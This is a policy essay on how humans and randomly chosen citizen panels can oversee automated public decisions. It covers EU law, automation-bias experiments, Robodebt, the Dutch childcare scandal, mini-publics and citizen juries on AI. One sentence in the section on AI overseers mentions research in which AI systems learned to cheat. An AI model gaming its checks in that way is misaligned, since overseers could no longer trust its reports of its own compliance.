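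A veto protects people only when doing nothing is safer for them. A defendant goes free if the jury refuses to convict, and a panel that blocked a demand for repayment would protect a benefit claimant in much the same way. But if a panel blocked the refusal of a benefit, the claimant would still get no money unless the panel could also order the office to pay, and a veto can't make a bank lend either. A veto matters most when the state operates the system, because claimants have no other welfare office to try, whereas a rejected borrower can apply to another bank.

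### The legal duty to involve a human

European law relies mainly on a simpler safeguard, a human reviewer. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way.

Ireland's Data Protection Commission lists three exceptions in *Your rights in relation to automated decision making, including profiling*: the person has expressly consented, the decision is necessary for a contract, or EU or national law authorises it. Under the first two, the person can ask for a human to intervene, give their side and contest the decision. But Article 22, as reproduced in Eduverse's *Automated individual decision-making*, requires intervention only "on the part of the controller", the organisation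 responsible for the decision, so the reviewer can be its employee.

The word "solely" also gives organisations a reason to add a person who changes nothing. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice made this harder in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit-scoring agency. It held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the lender relies heavily on the score, even though a person there makes the formal decision.

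The European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 in November 2025. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that the article would no longer be a prohibition with limited exceptions. The Council, which represents the member states, restored the "right not to be subject" wording in its May 2026 draft (Barczentewicz, 2026, *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee*). The Commission had also clarified that an automated decision can be necessary for a contract even if a human could have made it. The Council's draft moved that clarification into a recital, the explanatory part of a law.

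According to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, the Council agreed its negotiating position in October, but talks on a final text cannot begin until the European Parliament agrees its own. The original Article 22 applies until the Council and Parliament reach a deal.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers the design of "high-risk" AI systems, which include those that assess people's eligibility for public benefits, score their credit or help judges apply the law. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, the people overseeing such a system must be able to monitor, interpret and override it, and must be aware that they may rely on it too much. For remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in a crowd, at least two competent people must verify a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for some policing and border control.

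Nobody has to comply with Article 14 yet. Its main duties were due to start in August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed them.

| Type of high-risk system | Date from which Article 14 applies |
| --- | --- |
| Systems in listed areas of use, such as benefits, credit and courts | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
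| Systems meant for public authorities and already in use before those dates | 2 August 2030 at the latest |

Other systems already in use are exempt unless their design changes significantly. A welfare office that starts using a system in November 2027 could therefore run it for more than two and a half years before Article 14 applies, and a private lender that never redesigns its system could avoid the duty altogether.

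### How well human reviewers catch mistakes

Both articles assume that a person who looks at a machine's output will notice when it is wrong. In 1999 the psychologist Linda Skitka and two colleagues tested this with students monitoring a simulated cockpit. Some had a computer aid that usually warned them of problems but sometimes failed to. Students without the aid responded to 97 percent of the events it missed, while those with the aid responded to only 59 percent.

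Skitka and other colleagues then found that pairs of people were just as likely as individuals to overlook events that the aid missed and to follow its wrong instructions. Warning participants about automation bias made them less likely to follow wrong instructions, but they overlooked events as often as before. These results are a problem for the EU's two-person rule, although the rule requires the two people to verify a match separately. They also suggest that a panel of twelve could be as complacent as one reviewer if it began with the machine's answer.

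Recent experiments used tasks closer to the decisions that Article 14 covers. In *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025), Alexia Gaudeul and colleagues at the European Commission's research centre asked 1,400 professionals in Italy and Germany to make hiring and lending decisions with an AI's advice. They followed a discriminatory AI as often as one designed to be fair. In interviews, some said they put their company's interests ahead of fairness.

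Kyra Wilson and colleagues found a similar effect in *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), in which 528 people screened job applicants. Without AI advice, they chose candidates of different races at equal rates. When a simulated AI favoured one race, they favoured it too, in up to 90 percent of decisions.

Training does not seem to solve the problem. In another 2025 experiment, Ihsan Qazi and colleagues gave 44 doctors in Pakistan advice from a language model on six medical cases. All the doctors had taken a 20-hour course on AI. Those who received only correct advice scored about 85 percent for their diagnoses, while those who received deliberately wrong advice in three cases scored about 73 percent. The experiment was small, but the doctors had more relevant expertise than most officials who check a benefits system.

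Other research is more encouraging. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc (2023) ran three experiments in the Netherlands, one of them with civil servants, and found that people were no more likely to follow advice from an algorithm than the same advice from a human expert. Maria De-Arteaga and colleagues (2020) found that child welfare workers in a Pennsylvania county were less likely to follow a risk score when a technical fault had made it wrong, even though overriding a score could require a supervisor's approval. The workers could see other information about the family, which may be why they did better than the students in the cockpit.

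Reviewers therefore catch some mistakes, but an institution cannot assume they will catch enough. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), the policy scholar Ben Green examined 41 policies that require such oversight. Green argues that people mostly cannot do what the policies expect of them, and that the policies also make faulty algorithms look acceptable. An agency can answer objections to the system by pointing to the reviewer, and others can blame the reviewer when it fails.

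Green would require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all and to provide evidence that the planned human oversight works. The public would then have to review and approve that justification before deployment. This would move the main check from individual decisions to the decision to deploy, where a veto protects the most people. The 2025 experiments strengthen Green's case for demanding evidence first, since even professionals and trained doctors followed bad advice. But the experiments provide no evidence that members of the public would judge the agency's justification well.

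### What a lone reviewer lacks

Many reviewers work for the organisation whose system they check. In 2014, Poland's job centres introduced software that sorted unemployed people into three groups, which determined the help they could get. Clerks could change the result but did so in fewer than 1 in 100 cases. Researchers who studied the scheme attributed this partly to lack of time and fear of repercussions from supervisors. The software could have been right, so the low override rate doesn't prove that oversight was bad. But fear of a supervisor is a poor reason to agree with the software, and jurors don't have this fear because they have no supervisor.

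A reviewer who disagrees with an AI may also be alone. In the 1950s the psychologist Solomon Asch asked people to compare the lengths of lines after several actors had given the same wrong answer. The participants went along with the actors about 37 percent of the time, but only about a quarter as often when one other person gave the right answer. The comparison is loose, because someone checking an AI faces a machine instead of a crowd. Still, a clerk who doubts the AI's decision usually can't look for an ally among eleven other people, as a juror can.

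Jurors can take as long as they need to decide, but a person reviewing automated decisions may have only seconds for each one. The American news organisation ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at the health insurer Cigna had rejected more than 300,000 claims over two months after software flagged them, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed the report, saying the process sped up payment for routine tests and treatments. But no one can read a patient's file in 1.2 seconds, so even a correct rejection made that quickly would have been made without reading it.

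A jury's acquittal is also final, whereas a manager can usually reverse a reviewer's decision, give the file to someone else or tell staff to override the system less often. Giving reviewers more time would be fairly easy, and a law could forbid managers to punish them. Making their decisions final is harder, because nobody could then correct a decision made by a single employee. Final decisions would be safer if a group made them.

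### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme shows what happens when nobody outside the government can stop a system. People on benefits report their income every fortnight, and their payment for that fortnight depends on it. From 2015 the government took each person's annual income from tax records, divided it evenly across the year's fortnights and treated any difference from the reported figures as a possible debt.

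Suppose a woman earns A$1,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job and correctly reports no income while she claims benefits. Averaging spreads her A$13,000 over 26 fortnights, so she appears to have earned A$500 in every fortnight of her claim. The system then issues her a debt based on income she did not have during those fortnights. The government expected people in her position to disprove the debt, sometimes with payslips from years before.

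Staff had previously checked about 20,000 such discrepancies a year by hand. By late 2016 the automated scheme was sending about 20,000 letters a week. A federal judge who approved a settlement in 2021 found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.73 billion from about 433,000 people.

In principle, the scheme could have failed at the start, because government lawyers advised in 2014 that averaging in this way did not fit the law. But the proposal that went to ministers left out their advice. A citizen panel that heard only from the department would probably have approved the proposal too, just as a grand jury usually approves charges after hearing only from the prosecutor. The panel could have stopped the scheme only if someone had the right to see the legal advice and argue against the scheme.

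The next opportunity came with rulings on individual cases. In March 2017 Terry Carney, a law professor who sat on the tribunal that heard benefit appeals, ruled that an averaged figure did not prove a debt. Other members made similar rulings. The department accepted the rulings in those cases without appealing, so they stayed unpublished and it kept using averaging against everyone else. The government abandoned the method only in November 2019, when it was about to lose a case in the federal court.

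A jury in Carney's place would have done no better, because its verdict would also have covered only one debt. The rulings needed to affect the rule itself. For example, the law could have suspended all similar debts once a set number of hearings had found the same fault. Lay people could easily have understood that fault, since one example worked on a calculator shows why averaging is unfair to someone who worked for half the year.

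### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax authority wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents as fraudsters over their childcare benefit claims. Some had to repay a whole year's benefit because of small mistakes, such as failing to pay part of their own share of the childcare cost. The debts could reach tens of thousands of euros, and families lost homes and jobs. The government resigned over the scandal in January 2021.

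Software was only part of the cause. From 2013 the authority used a model that scored applications for risk, partly on whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) reports that an official then reviewed the applications with the highest scores but received no information about why their scores were high. The scheme therefore had the human reviewer that Green's 41 policies call for, but this did not prevent the harm.

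Independent judges did not prevent it either. The country's highest administrative court upheld the full-repayment rule for years, until it reinterpreted the law in October 2019. Jurors would have been better placed in one respect, because juries have spared defendants like a parent who owed a few hundred euros and received a demand for €20,000. Community conscience and nullification could both have helped if a panel had been able to cancel the demand without giving reasons.

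But a panel might have been harsh when the authority was designing the rule. In 2013 Dutch news media reported that Bulgarian gangs were cheating the benefits system, and members of parliament demanded tougher action. Citizens chosen by lot that year might well have supported making fraudsters repay everything, because they would have been thinking of gangs rather than a mother who had missed a payment. A panel would have been most useful a few years later, hearing the cases of actual families. This is a reason to have a panel review decisions even after another panel has approved the rule.

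### A million decisions a year

A court can give every defendant a hearing because it has few defendants. If a system makes a million decisions a year and a panel of 12 can hear five cases a day, hearing them all would take 2.4 million person-days, so most decisions will have to go without a hearing.

A random sample is enough to measure common mistakes. With *n* cases and a true error rate *p*, the margin of error is about 1.96 × √(*p*(1−*p*)/*n*). For 400 cases, it is at most 5 percentage points, and about 3 if the system is wrong 10 percent of the time. Hearing 400 cases takes 80 days of sittings, or 960 person-days, which is expensive, but a government department could afford it.

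The sample could easily miss rare but serious mistakes. If one decision in 1,000 is gravely wrong, which would mean 1,000 ruined families a year, the probability that the 400 sampled cases include none of these mistakes is 0.999^400, or about 67 percent. The panels would need to review about 3,000 cases, which would take about 7,200 person-days, to have a 95 percent chance of finding even one.

Cases must therefore also come from complaints and appeals. In 1984, the political scientists Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz drew a similar distinction between two ways for a legislature to watch officials. It can send out "police patrols" to look for trouble, much as a random sample does, or set up "fire alarms" that let citizens report it, as complaints do.

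Complaints can make the search much more efficient. Suppose 10,000 people appeal, including 300 of the 1,000 who received gravely wrong decisions. About 3 percent of appeals would then involve a grave mistake, and a random sample of 400 would contain about 12 such mistakes. The chance that the sample contained none would be about one in 200,000.

These numbers are invented, and real complaints are a biased sample. Many Australians paid debts they did not owe because they assumed the government was right or because they could not find old payslips. People who are ill, afraid of officials or unable to read the letter are less likely to complain, and they may suffer the most. The panels therefore need random cases to see how often the system goes wrong, including for people who don't complain, as well as complaints to see where it does the worst damage.

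Software repeats its mistakes, which can help overseers. For example, the same method of averaging income produced most of the false Robodebt demands. If a panel could order the operator to find every case with the same feature, one hearing might correct thousands of decisions.

### AI that oversees AI

An AI overseer could read all million decisions and rerun each one with a different name or nationality. *All Rise for the Honourable Robot Judge?*, by Chesterman, Bennett Moses and Pagallo, discusses how far such systems could help regulate AI. Chesterman, who wrote the main article, suggests building legal limits into the software and having it report on its own compliance. He thinks a machine would be more candid about its mistakes than a person with something to lose, though he notes research in which AI systems learned to cheat.

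Chinese courts already use software to oversee human judges. It shows a judge similar past cases and issues an "abnormal judgment warning" if the proposed ruling differs greatly. Such a tool can catch careless or corrupt rulings, but it treats past practice as the standard. In the Netherlands it would have flagged the first proposed ruling to spare a family from full repayment, but none of the harsh rulings before it.

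The value of an AI overseer depends on the question it is given. If the Australian government had used one to check whether each debt followed the averaging rule, it would have approved nearly all of them. A good current model might well have identified averaging as unlawful if asked about that instead, given how accurately GPT-5 applied clear legal rules in Posner and Saran's experiment. But the government's own lawyers had already advised in 2014 that it was unlawful. The claimants lacked someone who could make the government act on that advice, and an AI overseer run by the same government cannot do that.

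Chesterman reaches a similar conclusion by comparing AI self-regulation with industry self-regulation. He argues that self-regulation can produce useful standards, but politically accountable people must set the limits and have the final say. He adds that if the law forbids handing some government decisions to machines, the same machines cannot be left to enforce the ban. An AI overseer from another company would partly answer this objection. But different models tend to make the same mistakes, so it could miss the first system's errors, and somebody would still have to choose it, instruct it and decide whether to obey it.

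AI overseers are therefore most useful for finding cases that people should hear. They could search the decisions that nobody complained about, which would help claimants who stay silent. A panel would have to check the search by also hearing some of the cases that the AI had passed, but this check could miss many grave mistakes. If a panel heard 400 such cases and found no grave mistakes, it could be 95 percent confident only that the rate of grave mistakes was below about 0.75 percent. In a system that makes a million decisions a year, that would allow for up to 7,500 of them.

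## Deliberative mini-publics and how they differ from juries

A government that wanted citizens to review its automated decisions could build on mini-publics, which have existed since the 1970s. According to the OECD's *Citizen participation and deliberation*, public authorities in 28 OECD countries held at least 716 of them between 1979 and 2023, with more than 80,000 participants. In Germany, organisers launched or completed 58 in 2025, according to the website Bürgerrat's *2025 review* (2026). But almost all mini-publics answer general policy questions, such as how to cut carbon emissions, so their record is only indirect evidence about panels that would decide cases.

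### From the invitation to the vote

Recruitment usually has two stages. The organisers first post invitations, typically 10,000 to 20,000, to a random sample of the population, according to Česnulaitytė's *Models of representative deliberative processes*. They then draw the members by lot from the volunteers, balancing the draw so that the group matches the population in age, sex, place of residence, and income or education. Chwalisz and Česnulaitytė analysed 282 mini-publics for the OECD and found this method in 59 percent of them. Another 22 percent had a single stage, in which a polling company usually found people to fill demographic quotas.

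Ireland's Citizens' Assembly, which met from 2016 to 2018, is a good example of how a mini-public works. Its 99 members met for about one weekend a month, and a judge chaired the meetings (Farrell, Suiter and Harris, 2018, *‘Systematizing’ constitutional deliberation*). Members received briefing papers in advance and heard short talks by experts, who tried to be objective but sometimes took opposite sides on moral questions. On abortion, they also heard from campaign groups and from women who described their own experiences.

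After questioning the speakers, the members talked in groups of seven or eight, without cameras. A trained facilitator at each table kept the discussion respectful and gave everyone an equal chance to speak. The organisers changed who sat together after each weekend. The members then voted on recommendations, which went to parliament.

Other mini-publics follow the same steps on a different scale. The table gives average figures for three common formats and for the Citizens' Initiative Review, in which a panel writes a guide to a question voters are about to decide. The costs come from Česnulaitytė, in *Key trends*.

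| Format | Members | Meeting time | Output | Cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Citizens' jury | 34 | 4 days over 5 weeks | Joint recommendations | €67,000 |
| Citizens' assembly | 90 | 19 days over 47 weeks | Detailed joint recommendations | €1.8 million |
| Deliberative poll | 226 | 1.6 days | Members' individual opinions before and after | No data |
| Citizens' Initiative Review | 22 | 4.4 days | Key facts and arguments for voters | €89,000 |

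A citizens' jury is a small group that studies a policy or assesses election candidates, rather than trying anyone. The American Ned Crosby devised the format in 1971. Citizens' assemblies are larger and slower, and governments have mostly used them for constitutional questions. In a deliberative poll, the organisers survey the members before and after the discussion and publish how their opinions changed, without requiring them to agree.

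### Who accepts the invitation

Most people invited to join a mini-public do not reply. In 2019 the organisers of Climate Assembly UK wrote to 30,000 households and got 1,748 replies, about 6 percent. Balancing the group by age and income does not correct for other ways in which the people who reply may differ from everyone else.

Suppose half the public trusts the government and half does not. If 8 percent of the trusting half accept an invitation but only 2 percent of the distrustful half do, ten thousand letters would produce 400 trusting volunteers and 100 distrustful ones. In a panel drawn from these volunteers and balanced only by age, sex and income, about 80 percent would probably trust the government.

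Organisers can correct for an attitude if they ask about it. Climate Assembly UK also balanced its members by how worried they were about climate change. But Chwalisz and Česnulaitytė warn that such adjustments can make the public suspect organisers of manipulating the result. Organisers also have to guess which attitudes matter.

Payment helps recruit young people and people on low incomes, who otherwise tend to stay away. The Irish assembly did not pay its members, which probably contributed to its high turnover. Farrell and colleagues report that the assembly needed 152 recruits over 15 months to keep its 99 seats filled, and that only 73 members came to the last meeting. The organisers discovered that seven late recruits had not been randomly selected, which cast doubt on some close votes.

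Courts can punish people who ignore a jury summons, so juries include some people who would never volunteer. A jury is not a perfect sample either, because courts excuse some people and lawyers strike others, but compulsion matters for the distributed veto. People who distrust the government are probably more likely than others to ignore its invitation to a mini-public, and they are also the most likely to refuse what it asks for.

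### Point by point against a trial jury

| | Trial jury | Typical mini-public |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Service | Compulsory | Voluntary |
| Question | Whether one person is guilty of a charge | What to do about a general problem |
| Who sets the question | The prosecutor | The sponsor, usually a government |
| Information | Evidence from two opposed sides | Briefings and experts that the organisers choose |
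| Discussion | Jurors alone | Small groups with facilitators |
| Result | A verdict without reasons | Recommendations with reasons |
| Force | Binding, and an acquittal is close to final | Advisory |

A mini-public that considers a general question has no defendant before it, so it cannot nullify. It can openly recommend changing an unjust law, which would help many more people than one acquittal, but only if lawmakers agree. Members may also be less merciful when they discuss offenders in general than when they meet one. Politicians, for example, had imagined the Dutch parents as criminal gangs. A general question does suit community conscience in one respect, because members can explain what they think is reasonable and why, whereas lawyers have to guess this from a series of verdicts.

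Practitioners' guides advise against giving a mini-public a yes-or-no question, the kind a trial jury gets. But randomly chosen citizens can answer such questions. In 2017 the South Korean government asked 471 people to spend three days considering whether to finish two nuclear reactors. They recommended finishing them, and the government did.

A sponsor's control over the agenda is a bigger problem. The Irish parliament gave its assembly five topics, some of which came from bargaining between possible coalition partners. According to the Government of Ireland's *Agenda for Convention on Education agreed by Government*, the government chose four broad questions for a 2026 convention on schools and reserved 60 of the 150 seats for education stakeholders. One question was what "a shared vision for education for all" should be, which is so broad that the answers are unlikely to embarrass a minister.

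Prosecutors also choose which charges to bring, but they have to go to a jury to win a contested conviction, whereas a minister can usually adopt a policy without asking a mini-public. Mini-publics therefore lack most of the distributed veto that juries hold, whether or not their recommendations are binding.

Some places have given citizens more control. In the German-speaking part of Belgium, a permanent council of 24 people, most chosen by lot, decides which topics later panels will study, and the regional parliament must debate and answer the panels' recommendations. Madrid went further in January 2019, when it let a body of 49 randomly chosen residents send proposals to a local referendum. The city government changed hands that May, and by February 2020 politicians and civil servants had replaced the residents. Criminal juries are harder to abolish, as the British government found when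 it tried to restrict jury trials.

The choice of experts also gives organisers influence. Chwalisz and Česnulaitytė found that members had a right to request information or invite speakers in only 35 percent of cases. An organiser who tries to be neutral may still miss a problem that a defence lawyer would have looked for. Robodebt was such a case, because nobody presenting the scheme to ministers had a reason to raise the legal advice against it. Opposing advocates also have drawbacks, since they select facts to suit their clients and the richer side can often afford a better advocate.

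Facilitators help quieter members to speak, a task that in a jury room falls to the jurors themselves, if anyone does it. In surveys, most Irish members said they had been free to give their views and that others had respected them, though they were less sure that nobody had dominated the discussion. But facilitators work for the organisers, whereas the court keeps its staff out of a jury's discussion. A facilitator who wants agreement could discourage the stubborn dissent that a veto depends on.

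Written reasons improve legitimacy but expose panel members to criticism, so a panel that had to explain its mercy might be less merciful than a jury.

Advisory status is the greatest disadvantage of mini-publics, because a sponsor can ignore advice. The Irish government acted on abortion and set up a parliamentary committee on climate change, but by October 2018 it had not responded on the other three topics, although parliament's resolution had promised an answer to every recommendation. In 2016 a citizens' jury in South Australia rejected a plan to import nuclear waste, even though people thought the process was biased. The state has not convened a citizens' jury since, according to *Risks and lessons from the deliberative wave*.

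The OECD's figures look better. Among the 55 mini-publics for which it had data, authorities carried out more than half of the recommendations in 76 percent of cases and none in 11 percent. But the OECD lacked this information for about four in five of the mini-publics in its collection, and an authority that ignored its citizens' recommendations has little reason to record that it did. Authorities may also have already planned to do some of what the citizens recommended.

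### What deliberation changes

In September 2019, more than 500 registered American voters spent a long weekend near Dallas at a deliberative poll called America in One Room. James Fishkin, who invented the method, and his colleagues surveyed them before and after they discussed immigration, health care and three other divisive subjects. The share of Republicans who thought that undocumented immigrants should have to return home before applying to live in the United States fell from 79 percent to 40 percent. Democrats also supported some of their party's more expensive proposals less than before. A comparison group that stayed at home did not change in this way.

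The comparison makes it unlikely that the news caused these shifts, but it cannot separate the effect of discussion from the effects of the briefing materials or the experts. Voters willing to travel to Texas to talk politics with strangers may also be unusually open to persuasion. And a change of mind is not necessarily an improvement, since nobody can verify that an opinion on immigration is correct.

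Factual knowledge is easier to test, and Oregon's Citizens' Initiative Review provides the best evidence on it. Oregon's voters often decide proposed laws directly. Before some of these votes, 20 to 24 randomly selected voters spend four or five days questioning independent experts and the campaigns for and against a proposal. They then write one page with the main facts and the best arguments on each side, and the state prints this page in the pamphlet it sends to every registered voter.

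Gastil, Ársælsson and colleagues (2023), in *Deliberative panels as a source of public knowledge*, combined experiments on 13 such reviews in Oregon and four other states. They randomly varied what 10,872 voters read, then asked them whether statements about the proposal were true or false. Voters got 44 percent right without the citizens' page and between 54 and 60 percent right with it, depending on which of the researchers' summary figures is used. Voters who read only the citizens' page got 50 percent right, compared with 44 percent for those who read only the official guide.

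The gains were similar for Democrats and Republicans, so people were not just accepting the facts that suited their party. But most effects on individual questions were small, and the first review, about prison sentences, produced no gain. The experiments measured what readers learned, not whether the panels' judgements were wise.

This format is the closest of the four to a trial. The panel is small, the question has a yes-or-no answer, and two opposed sides present their cases directly to members who do not know the topic before they arrive. Its success suggests that a citizen panel could hear opposed advocates and still keep the benefits of facilitated discussion. Unlike a jury, the panel only informs the decision, which voters make.

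### The Irish referendums

Ireland has the best-known record of turning a mini-public's advice into law. Its Constitutional Convention, a body of 66 citizens and 33 politicians, recommended same-sex marriage, and 62 percent of voters approved it in 2015. In 2018, 66.4 percent voted to remove the constitution's ban on abortion. Glennon (2024), in *The future for citizens’ assemblies in Ireland*, calls this strikingly close to the 64 percent of citizens' assembly members who had voted for abortion without restriction.

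The match is weaker evidence of influence than it looks, because the assembly and the public voted on different questions and polls already showed strong support for liberal abortion laws before the assembly met. Suiter (2018) argues in *Lessons from Ireland's recent referendums* that the debate around the two mini-publics affected both turnout and how people voted. But voters did not always follow the mini-publics' advice. On the day they approved same-sex marriage, 73 percent rejected another Convention proposal, which would have let younger people stand for president.

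In March 2024 voters rejected two more amendments that followed a citizens' assembly, this one on gender equality. One would have extended the constitution's protection to families not based on marriage, and 67.7 percent voted against it. The other would have replaced a passage about women's duties in the home with one about care, and 73.9 percent voted against that, according to Mehr Demokratie's *No in referendums on gender equality*.

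The assembly wanted to require the state to take reasonable measures to support care in the home and the wider community, but the government changed the proposal to say only that the state would "strive to support" care within families. Farrell (2024), in *The debate*, blames the defeats partly on the government's dismissal of the assembly's wording. Glennon also points out that the government never explained what either amendment would change in practice, but accepts that it may be impossible to attribute a referendum result to one cause. Nobody knows whether the assembly's own wording would have passed.

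### Whether other people accept the results

Few people attend a mini-public, so its legitimacy depends on the people who don't. Paulis, Vittori and colleagues (2026) review earlier research in *A foot in the door?* and report that information about a mini-public often has only a small effect on outsiders' attitudes. Outsiders mostly judge it by whether they like its recommendations, much as Facebook users judged content moderation by whether they agreed with the decision. They also tend to prefer advisory mini-publics to binding ones.

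Paulis and colleagues surveyed people in Luxembourg before and after the country's first national climate assembly in 2022. Support for holding more assemblies rose most among participants and less among people who had only heard about the 2022 assembly. The increase was larger among those who liked the outcome. But people chose whether to follow news about the assembly, so those who did may already have been more open to the idea of holding more.

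A sponsor that ignores a mini-public may end up worse off than if it had never held one. Lisa van Dijk and Jonas Lefevere tested this in a survey experiment with 3,102 Belgians. Compared with an ordinary decision by politicians, a mini-public increased political support when the government adopted all its recommendations but reduced it when the government adopted none. This gives a government some reason to follow the advice, and perhaps a stronger reason to ask only questions on which it expects to agree with the panel.

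*“Co-construction” in deliberative democracy* reports contradictory answers from a survey about France's climate convention. More than 65 percent of respondents supported each measure the convention proposed for a referendum. But 74 percent of those who knew about the convention doubted that its members were representative, and only 28 percent of all respondents were confident that randomly chosen citizens could deliberate well on complex issues. Yet 63 percent wanted a permanent assembly of 150 such citizens with a veto over parliament. Distrust of politicians may explain this support better than trust in random selection, since Paulis and colleagues note that mini-publics are most popular with critics of representative democracy.

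### Lafont's objection

The philosopher Cristina Lafont argues that even widespread acceptance would not entitle a mini-public to make binding decisions. Her argument, from the book *Democracy without Shortcuts*, runs roughly as follows:

1. In a democracy, citizens should be able to see the laws they obey as their own, which requires some control over whoever makes them.
2. Members of a mini-public resemble the public when they arrive, but learning and discussion change their views.
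3. Their final views therefore no longer mirror those of the public, which has not been through the same process.
4. Citizens did not elect the members and cannot vote them out.
5. If the decision binds, everyone else has to defer to it blindly.

The argument creates a dilemma for supporters of binding mini-publics. An ordinary poll would be enough if deliberation changed nobody's mind, but if it changes many minds, as in America in One Room, the members can no longer claim to speak for people who still hold the members' original views.

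One reply is that people who resemble a voter are a useful guide for her even after they change their minds. If a Republican learns that half the Republicans who studied a question abandoned her view, she has some reason to doubt it, just as she might trust a friend who has read a contract she hasn't. This argument supports Oregon's reviews, where the voter can read the page and still vote as she likes. It does less to justify a binding decision, because having a reason to reconsider her view doesn't oblige her to obey someone else's.

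Another reply concerns the word "blind". Equality by Lot's *Democracy Without Shortcuts, A Critique* (2024) argues that the public could watch a lawmaking body chosen by lot, and that an elected chamber could check its decisions. But Lafont's *Against Anti-Democratic Shortcuts* distinguishes political blindness from a lack of information, and publishing the debates would address only the lack of information. The elected chamber is a better answer because it gives voters some control, though it also lets politicians overrule the panel. Lafont favours using mini-publics to stimulate public debate rather than to decide for the public.

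Most of what trial jurors do is less open to the objection, although they too are unelected, bind people who did not deliberate, and do not even give reasons. When jurors decide whether a witness lied, they apply a law that elected legislators can change, and their verdict sets no precedent. Outsiders defer to them mainly about the facts of one case, and a court can set aside a conviction on appeal.

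The objection becomes stronger when jurors decide what counts as "dishonest", and stronger still when they nullify, because they are overriding a law made by the public's representatives. Even then, an acquittal affects only one defendant and leaves the law in force. A panel that cancelled one family's benefit debt would need about as much deference from the public as a jury does, but one that set the threshold of suspicion for every claimant would need much more, unless an elected body could overrule it.

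## What citizen panels on AI have done so far

Citizen panels on AI have so far only given advice, so Lafont's objection to binding mini-publics has hardly arisen. Charities, regulators, researchers and governments have convened panels since 2018, and AI companies have run their own consultations. A few of these exercises were followed by a new law, official guidance or a change to a product, but none had the power to stop an AI system.

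### British juries on automated decisions

In 2018 the RSA, a British charity that promotes social change, held a citizens' jury. The AI company DeepMind commissioned and paid for it but had no part in designing or running it, according to the RSA's *Democratising decisions about technology*. A market research company recruited between 25 and 29 people who broadly mirrored the population of England and Wales. Over four days they considered under what conditions, "if any", organisations should use automated decision systems.

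The jurors could have rejected the AI systems altogether, but instead they set conditions, including unbiased training data, independent audits, a legal duty to explain decisions and a right to appeal. In many cases they wanted the software only to make predictions, with a trained person free to weigh other factors.

The jurors' trust depended heavily on who would use the software. They broadly supported its use in the National Health Service but distrusted facial recognition in policing, because they thought racism within the police would affect how officers used it. They were slightly more open to HART, a tool that helped Durham police choose which arrested people could avoid prosecution by joining a programme, though some questioned its 62 percent accuracy and its use of postcodes.

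The RSA thought a jury mirroring the whole population would drown out the experiences of minorities, so it also held two workshops with more than 20 young people from ethnic minorities, mainly men. One participant said that 70 percent accuracy is easy to accept for someone who is never at risk of being stopped and searched. A panel that judges what error rate is tolerable may therefore need more members from the groups that will suffer the errors than a proportional draw would provide.

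The RSA put the jurors' conditions into a toolkit, which organisations were free to ignore.

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law, and a health research centre commissioned the next British exercise, two citizens' juries in February 2019, one in Manchester and one in Coventry. *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* (van der Veer, Riste and colleagues, 2021) reports that 451 people applied and that most of the 36 chosen had answered an advert on a job website, although the Jefferson Center, which supplied the facilitators, describes the recruitment as random selection. The organisers picked 18 people for each jury to match the population in age, gender, ethnicity, education, employment and attitude to automation. Each juror received £500 for five days.

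The ICO wanted to know whether AI systems should explain their decisions even if that made them less accurate. The jurors chose between three imaginary systems in four situations: diagnosing a stroke, matching a donated kidney to a patient, selecting job applicants and making a criminal justice decision.

| System | Stroke | Kidney | Recruitment | Criminal justice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
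| A: less accurate than a human expert, full explanation | 0 | 1 | 7 | 15 |
| B: as accurate as an expert, partial explanation | 5 | 2 | 20 | 13 |
| C: more accurate than an expert, no explanation | 31 | 33 | 9 | 8 |

(Votes out of 36.)

The jurors wanted accuracy in medicine but gave much more weight to explanation elsewhere. They reasoned that a wrong diagnosis could kill a patient, whereas a rejected applicant could learn from an explanation. They also thought explanations help people find and correct a system's biases. Van der Veer and colleagues conclude that the public may value explanations in health care less than professionals often assume.

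Both juries had the same speakers, materials and facilitators. They mostly agreed, but on recruitment the Manchester jurors split equally between the three systems, while 14 of the 18 in Coventry chose system B. A government that had held only one jury would have received a clear answer in Coventry and none in Manchester. Eighteen people are too few for anyone to treat a single panel's vote as the public's considered view.

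The organisers also simplified the choice by fixing the accuracy of each system in advance. In reality, someone has to establish how accurate a system is, and an explanation can help expose a false claim. Kennedy and colleagues note that the ICO itself acknowledged that stressing the systems' accuracy without mentioning their limitations may have made jurors more trusting.

The ICO (2019) used these juries' findings, along with discussions with industry, in an interim report that outlined planned guidance. It published the guidance in 2020 with the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI research. The guidance is not legally binding. It advises organisations to fit an explanation to its context, which is consistent with how the jurors voted.

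### The Brussels electricity jury

In Brussels, researchers convened a citizens' jury on an AI system that would decide which households get electricity during shortages. They recruited 100 volunteers online and on the street and drew 20 by lot, balanced to represent the city's residents. Only 14 came to the first eight-hour session, 12 to the second and nine to the third, although the researchers paid the jurors and held the sessions at weekends.

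The researchers asked the jurors which households and values the system should put first and what limits it should respect. *Deliberating the algorithmic future* (Pop Stefanija and Heyman, 2026) reports that the jurors agreed on seven principles. These include meeting everyone's basic needs, favouring disadvantaged people and never cutting off a home without first checking its situation.

In one exercise, the jurors had to choose between two fictional households they knew very little about. They argued about solidarity and vulnerability, and recognised that a system making such choices would probably ignore important details. Pop Stefanija and Heyman concluded from this that some ethical dilemmas may be too complex for AI to resolve.

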